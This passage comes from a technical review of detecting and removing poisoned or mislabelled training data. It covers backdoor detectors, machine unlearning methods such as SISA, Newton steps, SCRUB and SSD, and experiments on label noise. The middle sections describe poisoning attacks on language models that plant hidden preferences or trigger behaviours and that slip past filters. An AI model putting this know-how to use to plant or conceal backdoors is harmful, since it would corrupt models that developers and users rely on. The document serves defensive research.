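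Detectors rely on different assumptions about the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples have distinctive features, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when k training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is

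s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor trigger must be a strong feature for at least some values of k, the number of training images that contain it, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger when k is zero but does when k is large enough. If another feature is stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger instead. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strength with datamodels, training 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then searched for groups of training images that strongly affected the model's output on one another, removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained.

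The comparison of detectors tests the argument, since each method should fail when its assumption is false. The table shows corrected accuracy, in percent, after retraining for four of the eight settings. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% before any removal.

| Attack and poisoned share | No removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
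|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Correct labels, distorted images, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, undistorted images, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Inverse self-paced learning did best in six of the eight settings. As predicted, it failed on poisoned images that were undistorted and correctly labeled. Such images help a model classify clean images even though they contain a trigger, and the method assumes that poisoned images don't help. Spectral signatures did poorly on poisoned images with wrong labels, which conflicts with the results of Tran and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of spectral signatures and used a different network and different attacks, so the two studies don't show which difference caused the conflict.

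The strongest-feature assumption can fail too. When 5% of images were poisoned and wrongly labelled, models trained on random halves of the data learned the trigger fully. Adding one more poisoned image then made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The strength scores separated poisoned from clean images only slightly better than chance until Khaddaj and colleagues switched to random subsets of 30% of the data. The method also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

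*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers that worked on models nobody had poisoned, then tested whether activation clustering could detect images containing them. The silhouette scores for image sets with and without the triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with them.

The argument is strong against any claim that all backdoors can be detected from the data alone, but it matters less for repair. If adding a hat makes a model answer "cat", the model has a fault whether an attacker or a photographer put the hats in the training data. Developers who have seen that fault know the answer is wrong, which they could not have learned from the training data alone. Delta-Influence uses this knowledge, so it doesn't need to identify which learned features are suspicious.

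### Hidden preferences in language models

In language models, even a detector given detailed information about the attack may find nothing to remove. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training answers that look like ordinary short replies but teach a model to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They compared filters given no information about the attack with filters that had such information, including a language model given a full description of the attack and its target.

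No filter in this comparison flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, similar to the share of clean examples they flagged. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a more conventional attack that used an odd trigger word. After the informed language model filtered the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% after a tenth of the data was removed at random.

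Rewriting every answer with another model helped more, though unevenly. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced the rate for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% but raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Spectral signatures left all four preferences about as strong as before, and activation clustering slightly reduced some of them. The most successful detector, which had trained on poisoned examples for the exact subjects in the attack, eliminated only the preference for Stalin.

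These failures of spectral signatures and activation clustering are not very surprising, because both methods need a clean majority for comparison and Draganov and colleagues had poisoned every example in the main experiments. A mixed dataset would be a fairer test of the two methods. Draganov and colleagues did test the informed language model and the rewriting on a mixed dataset, in which half the examples were clean and the preference appeared only after a trigger, and the attack survived both. They did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned answers.

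Questioning the model after training was more successful. When auditors asked directly about its preferences, a language model judging the answers noticed something wrong in every test of the plain attack and in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. This method did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger. Even a successful audit doesn't show which training examples are bad, so developers may have to discard everything from the suspect source.

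Testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can also be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 examples poisoned to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger. They suggest that the clean examples, which lack the trigger, help the model connect answering in German with the trigger instead of with the task in general.

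### Auditing a model without its training data

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for attacks that insert particular content whenever a model performs one kind of task, such as writing verse. The task itself sets off the fault, so there is no separate trigger to reconstruct. The method needs no training data or access to the weights, but it needs the model from before fine-tuning.

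The method first gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task. It compares the probabilities that they assign to each possible next word or word fragment and selects the three tasks with the largest average difference. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage compares full responses. It reports poisoning if at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses on a task share a word or phrase that the original model never used on that task. The second stage flagged none of 430 checks on clean models, but would have flagged 96 without the comparison to the original model.

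In the main test, Sun and colleagues audited 108 poisoned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each had trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task in 56 of the models. It did better on stronger attacks, identifying 45 of the 53 that inserted their content in at least 60% of responses. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning had taught that model to repeat "make sure".

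The method missed some strong attacks because its assumptions failed. Two inserted the word "Birds" into verse, where the original model also used it. Others inserted different members of a category, such as various countries, so no single word recurred often enough for the method to detect. In four cases, the first stage left the poisoned task off its list of three. This happened more often when the ordinary training data covered more kinds of task. With 40 or 100 kinds instead of 20, the method identified the poisoned task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of candidates, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

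A successful audit gives developers a task and a suspicious word or phrase. If they have the training data, they can search that task's examples for that word or phrase and start a forget set with the matches. This search will miss poisoned examples that express the same idea in other words.

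## How is an example's effect removed without full retraining?

Once developers have a forget set, they can remove its effect exactly by retraining on the retain set, but this takes a full training run. Some methods that need less compute match retraining exactly or within a proven margin, but they work only for simple models or for models that developers prepared for removal before training. For ordinary deep networks, researchers mostly use heuristics, which adjust the trained weights and carry no guarantee.

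### Subtracting an example from stored sums

Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), start from the fact that many simple learning algorithms use the training data only through a few sums. If developers store those sums with the model, they can subtract an example's contribution and recompute the model from what is left. For a sum G of some function g over all training examples, removing example z gives

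new G = G − g(z)

In a naive Bayes spam filter, for example, the sums are just counts of how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word. Suppose an attacker sends 50 junk messages containing the word "meeting" to an address that the developers use to collect spam. The filter now has 250 spam messages, and 60 of them, or 24%, contain "meeting". Subtracting the 50 injected messages from both counts leaves 10 of 200, or 5%.

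The subtraction changes how the filter treats new mail. Suppose 150 of its 750 legitimate training messages contain "meeting". The injected messages raise the estimated chance that a message with this word is spam to 60/210, or about 29%. After the subtraction, it is 10/160, or about 6%. The removal is exact because a filter trained from scratch without the 50 messages would have the same counts.

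Injected examples can also affect which features a detector uses. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, chooses its features with a statistical test based on four counts for each feature. Cao and Yang therefore update those counts too and choose the features again. On their largest dataset, this removed an example in under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

Other algorithms, such as k-means clustering, repeat a calculation until the result stops changing, and each round's sums depend on the previous round. Cao and Yang subtract the example's contribution from the final round's sums, then resume the algorithm on the remaining data. For a detector of malicious PDF files, resuming took 2.4 rounds on average and starting from scratch took 42, although the dataset was so small that the total running time hardly changed.

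Resuming training gives the same result as retraining if the algorithm can reach only one end point. If it can reach several, Cao and Yang count the removal as complete when retraining could have reached the same end point from some allowed starting point. This is weaker than the (ε, δ) standard, which requires resuming and retraining to produce each kind of model about equally often.

Subtracting an example's contribution doesn't work for a neural network, even though its gradient is also a sum over examples. Each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier example. Removing a photograph from the first batch, for instance, would change every later gradient. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that the error from ignoring these changes can grow without limit over the many steps a deep network needs.

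### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues instead limit how far an example's influence can spread. Their method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one network on each shard, with no exchange of information between networks.
3. To classify a new input, let the networks vote.
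4. To remove an example, retrain only the network whose shard contains it.

cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) gives the example of a million training examples in ten shards. Removing one example means retraining on 99,999 examples instead of 999,999.

Slicing reduces the computation a little further. Developers divide each shard into slices, train on the first, save the weights, then add the next slice and continue training, repeating this until all the slices are included. To remove an example from the seventh slice, they reload the weights saved before that slice was added and resume training without the example. The saving is limited because later stages train on more data and take longer. With ten slices, removing one random example takes on average 70% as much computation as retraining the whole shard, and adding more slices can't reduce this below two thirds.

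The method is exact for any kind of network, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the forget set grows. If developers remove K random examples together from N examples in S shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that a given shard contains at least one of the K examples. The table applies the formula to 50,000 images in 20 shards.

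| Images removed | Images to retrain on | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,499 | 5% |
| 10 | 20,053 | 40% |
| 60 | 47,636 | 95% |
| 500 | 49,500 | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found in experiments that sharding no longer speeds up retraining once removals exceed about three times the number of shards. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues calculate that changing 150 examples is enough to affect all 20 shards. Debugging often requires removing hundreds of examples at once, whereas requests from people who want their data deleted may arrive one at a time.

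Using more shards doesn't solve the problem, because each network then learns from less data. On three fairly simple datasets, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points when more than 20 shards were used. The drop was larger on harder tasks with few examples per category, where voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

Sharding could suit debugging better if developers grouped the data by source. If they put all of one supplier's data in a single shard and later learn that its labels are bad, they can retrain just that shard's network. Until they do, that network has only one vote in 20. With random shards, 500 poisoned images among 50,000 would give each shard about 25, and every network could learn the backdoor. But developers have to choose the grouping before training, when they may not know which source is corrupt.

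### Correcting the weights in one step

The influence function estimates how the parameters would shift if training had left out an example, so developers can also apply that shift to the model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use a slightly more accurate version called a Newton step:

new θ = θ + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the removed example's loss, including its share of any penalty on large parameters. H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the total loss on the remaining examples. The influence function instead uses the Hessian of the total loss on all the examples.

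In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 14, removing 14 with a Newton step moves the fit from 5 to 2, the mean of the remaining numbers, while the influence function moves it only to 2.75. The Newton step is exact for squared error because the curvature stays the same as the parameters change.

In logistic regression the curvature changes with the parameters, so the step stops slightly short of the new optimum or goes past it. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient that remains there, which would be zero at the exact optimum. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, they prove that after removing m of n examples together the remaining gradient is no larger than

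m² / (λ² (n − m))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Removing 100 examples together multiplies the limit by about 10,000. Removing them one at a time, with a new Hessian each time, multiplies it by only about 100.

Even a tiny remaining gradient could reveal something about a deleted example. To hide it, developers add a random linear term to the loss before training, which shifts the optimum by an unpredictable amount. The size of this term sets a removal budget. Each removal uses up part of the budget, as measured by an upper bound computed from the data, and developers must retrain once the budget is gone. Within the budget, the method meets the (ε, δ) standard, which Guo and colleagues call certified removal.

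The noise reduces accuracy. In a test on photographs of scenes, a model that could support over 10,000 removals was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. Each removal took about half a second, while retraining took two minutes.

Someone debugging a model can usually leave the noise out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that approximately optimal parameters are enough for correcting mislabelled data, because no private information needs protecting. They also found that removing unusual examples, such as oddly shaped handwritten digits, requires the largest corrections to the parameters. Mislabelled examples will often be among these, since they tend to have high self-influence.

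The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss surface, which deep networks don't have. Guo and colleagues therefore take features from a network trained on public data and apply the Newton step only to a linear classifier on top. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) also divides a deep network into a feature extractor and a linear classifier. For debugging, this works only if the corrupted data was not used to train the extractor. A network that has learned a trigger changes its features when the trigger appears, and correcting the last layer does not undo that change.

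Removal is harder when a model has many parameters, even if the model is linear. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models whose number of parameters grows with the number of examples. For these models, one Newton step is not accurate enough to remove even a single example, and developers need at least two.

### Replacing a wrong label

Deleting a mislabelled photograph also discards a useful picture. Warnecke and colleagues adapt the influence correction to replace the wrong label, as if the model had trained on the right one. If z is the example with its old label and z̃ is the same example with the new one, the two versions of the correction are

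new θ = θ − τ × [∇L(z̃, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]

new θ = θ − H⁻¹ × [∇L(z̃, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]

When several labels are wrong, each gradient in the brackets is a sum over all affected examples. The first formula uses a step size τ that developers choose. The second uses the curvature of the loss, and *Machine Unlearning: A Survey* (2023) notes that its inverse Hessian is an approximation.

Suppose the 14 in the list of four numbers was a typo for 4. At a fit of 5, the gradient is 2 for 4 and −18 for 14, a difference of 20. Each number contributes a curvature of 2, for a total of 8, so the second formula moves the fit by −2.5, to 2.5. This is the mean of the corrected list, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Deleting 14 would have given 2. The first formula gives 3 with a step size τ of 0.1 but overshoots to −5 with a τ of 0.5, so a badly chosen step size can leave the model worse than before.

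Replacing a label has another advantage over deleting the example when a classifier has memorised the wrong label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. Once a model is almost certain that a ship is a "frog", all these gradients are close to zero, so a small step that only deletes the example hardly changes the model. Replacing "frog" with "ship" subtracts the old label's gradient from the new label's, and the probabilities cancel. The resulting gradient has a fixed size, however certain the model was, and a step against it lowers the score for "frog" and raises the score for "ship".

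The first formula needs only the affected examples, so developers can use it even if they no longer have the rest of the data. Warnecke and colleagues also use the formulas to change inputs, for example to replace a credit card number in a language model's training text with random digits. Their guarantee covers only models with a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For deep networks they rely on experiments. Like any other way of correcting labels, the method can't help with open-set images.

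### Removing a memory with Bayes' rule

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno and colleagues, 2022) combines the search for harmful examples with their removal. It treats training as updating beliefs about which parameters are right. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier belief in each setting θ by the probability that θ gives to the new data. To take harmful examples C out again, one divides by their probability:

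p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

Nobody can compute these beliefs exactly for a deep network. Tanno and colleagues adapt elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing what it learned earlier. This method summarises the earlier belief by the current parameters θ̂ and a number F_i for each parameter, which measures how much the model's predictions depend on it. With this summary, removal means finding the θ that maximises

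loss on C − ½ × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ̂_i)²

The first term rewards parameter settings that fit the harmful examples badly. The second penalises changes to parameters that the other predictions depend on. For the four numbers, with C containing only 14, the expression is (14 − θ)² − ½ × 8 × (θ − 5)², which is largest at θ = 2, the correct mean. Replacing the loss on C with its linear approximation at θ = 5 moves the maximum to 2.75, the influence estimate. More generally, Tanno and colleagues state that their framework includes influence functions and some earlier deletion methods as special cases.

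In a deep network, the result depends on how accurate the summary is. Giving each parameter one number ignores how parameters interact, and the penalty describes the loss surface only near the current parameters. Removing the effect of a harmful example that shaped the network early in training may require a change too large for this approximation to remain accurate.

### Fine-tuning and gradient ascent

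Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish methods with a proof of removal from heuristics, whose success developers have to test. The simplest heuristic is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on the retain set alone:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the loss on the retain set

This method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose what they learned from examples they no longer see. It resembles Cao and Yang's approach, which removes an example and then resumes an iterative algorithm.

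Fine-tuning is suited to errors that examples in the retain set can correct. If a ship labelled "frog" has lowered the model's confidence on similar ships, training on correctly labelled ones raises it again. A backdoor is harder to remove. If the forget set contains every image with the trigger, the loss on the retain set is the same whether or not the model has the backdoor, so fine-tuning would remove it only by accident. If some poisoned images remain in the retain set, fine-tuning maintains the backdoor. Goel and colleagues raise the same objection to every method that learns only from the retain set, including SISA.

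Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, so that the loss on those examples rises:

new θ = θ + η × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent is very quick and needs no other data, but its updates keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the wrong answer. This is because the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label, which has no upper limit. The loss is 0.7 when the probability is one half, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. The process also speeds up, because the push on the label's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, which is tiny at first for a memorised example and grows as that probability falls. Santana and Cordeiro kept ascent from diverging with a learning rate of 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the rate they used for other methods.

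Gradient ascent also doesn't use the correct label. If a ship is mislabelled "frog", gradient ascent makes the model less likely to predict "frog" for that image, but the model could just as well predict "truck" as "ship", and it may get worse at recognising real frogs.

A high loss on the forget set is poor evidence of a repair, because even a model retrained without the removed examples can classify them correctly. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that the retrained model will fail on these examples if they made up an entire class.

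Many methods combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. The two gradients can conflict, since a step that raises the loss on the forget set may also raise it on the retain set. MUNBa, one of the methods that Santana and Cordeiro compare, treats this as a bargaining problem. At each step it looks for an update direction that can't be improved for one objective without making it worse for the other.

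### Random relabelling

In random relabelling, developers replace each label in the forget set with one drawn at random from all the categories. They then train the model on these examples and the retain set together for a few passes. This gives the model new labels to learn for the forget set instead of pushing the loss up without limit.

Suppose the forget set contains 500 ships with white corners, all labelled "airplane". If they are randomly relabelled using ten categories, about 50 will keep the label "airplane", about 50 will get the correct label "ship", and the other 400 will get various other wrong labels. The white corner no longer predicts any category, so training on these labels discourages the model from using it. The ships in the retain set train the model to answer "ship" based on the rest of the picture.

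The new labels are mostly wrong, so training on them may teach the model to give every category the same probability on inputs like those in the forget set, since that is the best prediction when labels are purely random. If training continues for too long, the network can memorise the random labels one by one, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Developers who know the correct labels can use them instead and avoid both problems.

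### Distillation

In distillation, one network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Distillation methods for unlearning start the student as a copy of the faulty model and measure its distance from a teacher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d = Σ (teacher's probability) × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The sum runs over the categories. If the teacher gives "airplane" 90% and "ship" 10%, and the student gives each 50%, d is about 0.37. d is zero only when the probabilities match.

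SCRUB, which Meghdad Kurmanji and others introduced in 2023, uses the original model as the teacher. The student should match it on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. Training lowers the value of

average of [α × d + γ × loss] over the retain set − average of d over the forget set

where α and γ set the balance. SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set, which increase the distance there, and passes over the retain set, which repair the damage. It ends with passes over the retain set only. As in gradient ascent, the forget-set term rewards any departure from the old answer, so a ship with a white corner could become a "frog" as easily as a "ship".

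Bad Teacher, from Vikram Chundawat and others, trains a student model with two teachers. The student copies the original model on the retain set and an untrained network with random weights on the forget set. This gives the student a definite target on the forget set, so it can't drift away without limit. But the untrained network's outputs carry no information about the image, so a student that copies them closely will do no better than chance on the forget set.

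Both methods also preserve a backdoor if poisoned images remain in the retain set, because the student copies the original model's answers there.

### Choosing which weights to change

The heuristics described so far can change every weight in the network. If a fault depends on only some of the weights, changing just those should do less damage to the model's other behavior.

SalUn (saliency unlearning) selects weights with a mask. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set once, at the original weights. Weights whose gradient is large enough in magnitude get a mask value of 1, and the rest get 0. The original 2023 version then applies random relabelling and multiplies each weight's update by its mask value, so only the selected weights change. Santana and Cordeiro describe a variant in which the selected weights are updated by gradient ascent on the forget set and the others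 by ordinary training on the retain set.

A weight with a steep slope matters to the forget set, but it may matter just as much to other data. For example, a weight that helps detect edges affects the model's output for nearly every picture. The mask can therefore include weights that the model needs for ordinary inputs, and SalUn relies on the retain set to preserve their function.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Jack Foster and others introduced in 2023, compares the two directly. For every weight i, it computes an importance on the forget set, I_f, and an importance on the full training set, I_D. Importance is the average squared slope of the loss on each example with respect to that weight. The method then changes the weight only if

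I_f > α × I_D

in which case it multiplies the weight by λ × I_D / I_f, or by 1 if that number is greater than 1. The settings α and λ control how selective and how strong the change is.

Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight of 0.8 has an importance of 40 on the forget set and 2 on the full training set. The ratio is 20, which exceeds α, so SSD multiplies the weight by 2/40 and reduces it to 0.04. Another weight has importances of 40 and 20. Its ratio is only 2, which is below α, so SSD leaves it unchanged even though it is just as important to the forget set.

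SSD takes no training steps, so it doesn't teach the model the labels of any poisoned images that the search missed. Developers can also compute the importances on the full training set in advance and store them. Suppose 1% of the training images carry a trigger, and one weight has an importance of 40 on those images and zero on all others. Its average importance over the full training set is 0.4, so its importance on the poisoned images is 100 times the average. The ratio is the same whether developers have found all the poisoned images or a representative tenth of them.

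By the same calculation, SSD would probably work less well if annotators had swapped the labels of many cats and dogs, because the weights involved probably matter to correctly labelled cats and dogs too. These two classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, so a weight that matters equally to all their images and to no others has a ratio of 5. That is below the threshold in this example, so SSD would leave the weight unchanged. Developers could lower α, but SSD would then shrink more weights that the model needs for cats and dogs, and it has no later training step to repair the damage. The right settings depend on the network and the fault. Potion, a later method for cases where only some of the poisoned data has been identified, searches for them automatically.

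### What each method requires

Developers often can't choose freely among these methods because they may have lost the original data or trained the model without preparing for removal. In the table, "certified" means the method meets the (ε, δ) standard under the stated assumptions.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Preparation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sums (Cao and Yang) | Yes | Only for iterative algorithms | Sums saved with the model | Exact if the algorithm fixes its sums in advance |
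| SISA (Bourtoule and colleagues) | Only to locate the shards | Yes, for the affected shards | Separate networks and saved weights | Exact for any network |
| Newton step (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, or a stored Hessian | Noise in the training loss, for certification | Certified for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large parameters |
| Label replacement (Warnecke and colleagues) | Yes, with correct labels | Only for the version with curvature | Noise in the training loss, for certification | Certified for a strongly convex loss |
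| Bayesian removal (Tanno and colleagues) | Yes | Not if F is stored | F for each parameter | None for deep networks |
| Fine-tuning | Only to exclude it | Yes | None | None |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | None | None |
| Random relabelling | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| SCRUB | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Bad Teacher | Yes | Yes, at least in part | None | None |
| SalUn | Yes | Yes | None | None |
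| SSD | Yes | Not if importances are stored | Importances on the full training set | None |

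## When does removing mislabelled data help, and when does it hurt?

Most removal methods for deep networks carry no guarantee, so only experiments can show whether they improve a model trained on wrong labels. In August 2026, Santana and Cordeiro compared gradient ascent, fine-tuning, random relabelling, SalUn and MUNBa. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with label errors they had added themselves, so the forget set contained all the mislabelled examples and no others. Each method then made ten passes through the data it used, compared with 200 in the original training. They ran each test three times and did not tune the methods separately for each kind of noise.

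The most realistic test used Food-101N, which has about 310,000 food photographs in 101 categories and about 20% wrong labels. The forget set came from a list of errors supplied with the dataset. The last column of the table shows each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from retraining.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) | Share of retraining's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on everything | 71.30 | 703 | – |
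| Retrained | 74.19 | 422 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19 | 9 | −4% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84 | 36 | 53% |
| Random relabelling | 73.10 | 41 | 62% |
| SalUn | 72.86 | 45 | 54% |
| MUNBa | 72.75 | 91 | 50% |

Random relabelling took about a tenth as long as retraining and finished 1.09 percentage points behind it. But retraining gained only 2.89 points, so random relabelling missed more than a third of the possible improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, and the four methods that helped differ by only 0.35 points, which is too little to show which is best. Gradient ascent did slightly worse than the original model, although Santana and Cordeiro write that all five methods substantially outperformed that model.

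### The best method depends on the noise

The tests with artificial noise show larger differences. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the methods.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Fine-tuning | Random relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 20% | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 50% | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 80% | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 40% | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
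| CIFAR-10, image-dependent, 50% | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent, 30% | 61.4 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 80% | 36.5 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

Fine-tuning is enough for asymmetric noise, where the errors mix up similar-looking classes. It recovered most of the gap between the original model, which scored 89.4%, and the retrained one, which scored 93.3%. The correctly labelled examples in the retain set probably correct such errors directly. Fine-tuning works only if the list of errors is fairly complete, which Goel and colleagues do not assume in their cat-and-dog test.

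Relabelling has the clearest advantage over fine-tuning when labelling errors depend on the image. On CIFAR-100 with 30% of labels wrong in this way, it beat fine-tuning by 3.7 points. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that these systematic errors become part of how the network represents images, so training only on correct examples doesn't undo them. With 50% errors, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. Fine-tuning results varied by about three points between runs at some other noise levels, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

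When 80% of the labels are wrong at random, relabelling loses its advantage. The forget set then contains about 40,000 images and the retain set only 10,000. Random relabelling gives most of those 40,000 images another wrong label, which probably explains why, on CIFAR-100, it did worse than fine-tuning. MUNBa did best on CIFAR-10, with 79.7%, but on CIFAR-100 it had no clear lead over fine-tuning.

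Gradient ascent was the weakest method whenever the correct label was one of the available categories. It never trains the model on correct labels, and it changed the model little at the very low learning rate it needs. On the asymmetric noise it scored 89.5%, almost the same as the original model.

### When retraining makes the model worse

Santana and Cordeiro also tested open-set noise by replacing some CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images that had random CIFAR-10 labels. In some tests, they also gave random wrong labels to ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

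| Wrong labels / out-of-place images | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Random relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 30% | 95.11 | 93.77 | 93.31 | 90.46 | 91.86 |
| 0% / 60% | 95.11 | 90.98 | 93.16 | 88.37 | 90.57 |
| 30% / 30% | 89.34 | 75.64 | 81.45 | 89.20 | 89.32 |

When 60% of the training images were out of place, discarding them and retraining lowered accuracy by more than four points. Santana and Cordeiro explain that a picture of a train labelled "frog" doesn't contradict anything the model learns from real frogs, and it may help the network learn edges, textures and shapes that are useful for other images. The retrained network loses this benefit and has fewer images to learn from. Because Santana and Cordeiro kept the number of passes through the data the same, a smaller training set also meant fewer weight updates. They did not test these explanations separately.

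Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The original model scored 95.11% with both 30% and 60% out-of-place images, although replacing twice as many should have left far fewer real CIFAR-10 images. If the out-of-place images were instead added to the real ones, as Santana and Cordeiro suggest elsewhere, retraining would have used all the real images and should not have lost accuracy. The second and third rows both leave about 20,000 correctly labelled images for retraining, but their results differ by 15 points. Retraining did worse than the original model in every open-set test, but the size of the loss needs independent confirmation.

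A removal method that imitated retraining perfectly would meet the formal standard for deletion but make this classifier worse. In the tests with only out-of-place images, gradient ascent produced the most accurate repaired model, scoring 95.03% in the 30% test because it barely changed the original model.

Santana and Cordeiro argue that removal becomes useful again when the data also contain ordinary wrong labels. In the last row, SalUn beats retraining by almost 14 points but is no more accurate than the original model, which is a reason to choose SalUn over retraining but not over leaving the model alone.

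The test images all belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 categories, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat other inputs. The out-of-place images also had random labels, and leaving such images in might do more harm if their labels were consistently wrong. For example, if a web search had put hundreds of zoo maps under "cat", a model could learn to classify maps as cats.

### Incomplete and inaccurate lists

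Developers rarely have the perfect forget set used in these tests. Santana and Cordeiro therefore tested fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa with lists of between 25% and 100% of the random wrong labels. Accuracy rose steadily as the share increased, and even partial lists produced substantial gains. This is plausible for random errors, since each one harms the model separately. They claim that partial lists also help when errors depend on the image, but their experiment covered only random errors. They also did not test lists that include correct labels.

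*Removing Mislabeled Data from Trained Models via Machine Unlearning* (Sugiura, Okamura and Yanai, 2025) used a real detector and found that removal gave no improvement when many labels were wrong. An earlier version in Japanese, *ミスラベルデータの忘却による学習済みモデルの汎化性能の向上手法の提案*, gives detailed figures. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 2,000 images, some with flipped labels. They then flagged as many of the highest-loss images as there were wrong labels, so precision equals recall. All figures below are percentages.

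| Labels flipped | Detector's precision | Accuracy: original | Fine-tuning, true list | Fine-tuning, detected list | Retraining, detected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 83 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| 30 | 65 | 81.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 81.7 |
| 40 | 61 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 76.9 | 76.3 |

Fine-tuning with the true list repaired the model almost completely, even when 40% of labels were wrong. With the detected list, the model gained only 4.4 points. At that noise level the detector flagged 800 images, of which about 490 were mislabelled. It missed about 310 errors, which made up roughly a quarter of the remaining 1,200 images. Because the detector ranked images by loss, the errors it missed tended to be the ones the model had fitted best, so further training reinforced the model's mistakes.

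An inaccurate list of mislabelled examples can also make a model worse. With 30% of labels flipped, correcting the weights with an influence function lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 77.0%, and a Newton-style correction lowered it to 74.0%. Both corrections improved the model when they used the true list. The task is very simple, but these results suggest that better detection would help more than a better removal method when many labels are wrong.

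### Repairs that need no list of errors

Scaled Activation Projection avoids the search for wrong labels by looking for examples that are probably right. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAP*, select the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss and record the inputs that each network layer receives for them. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which these inputs vary and the share of the total variation, s, in each direction. The method keeps the following fraction of the signal in each direction:

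λ = αs / ((α − 1)s + 1)

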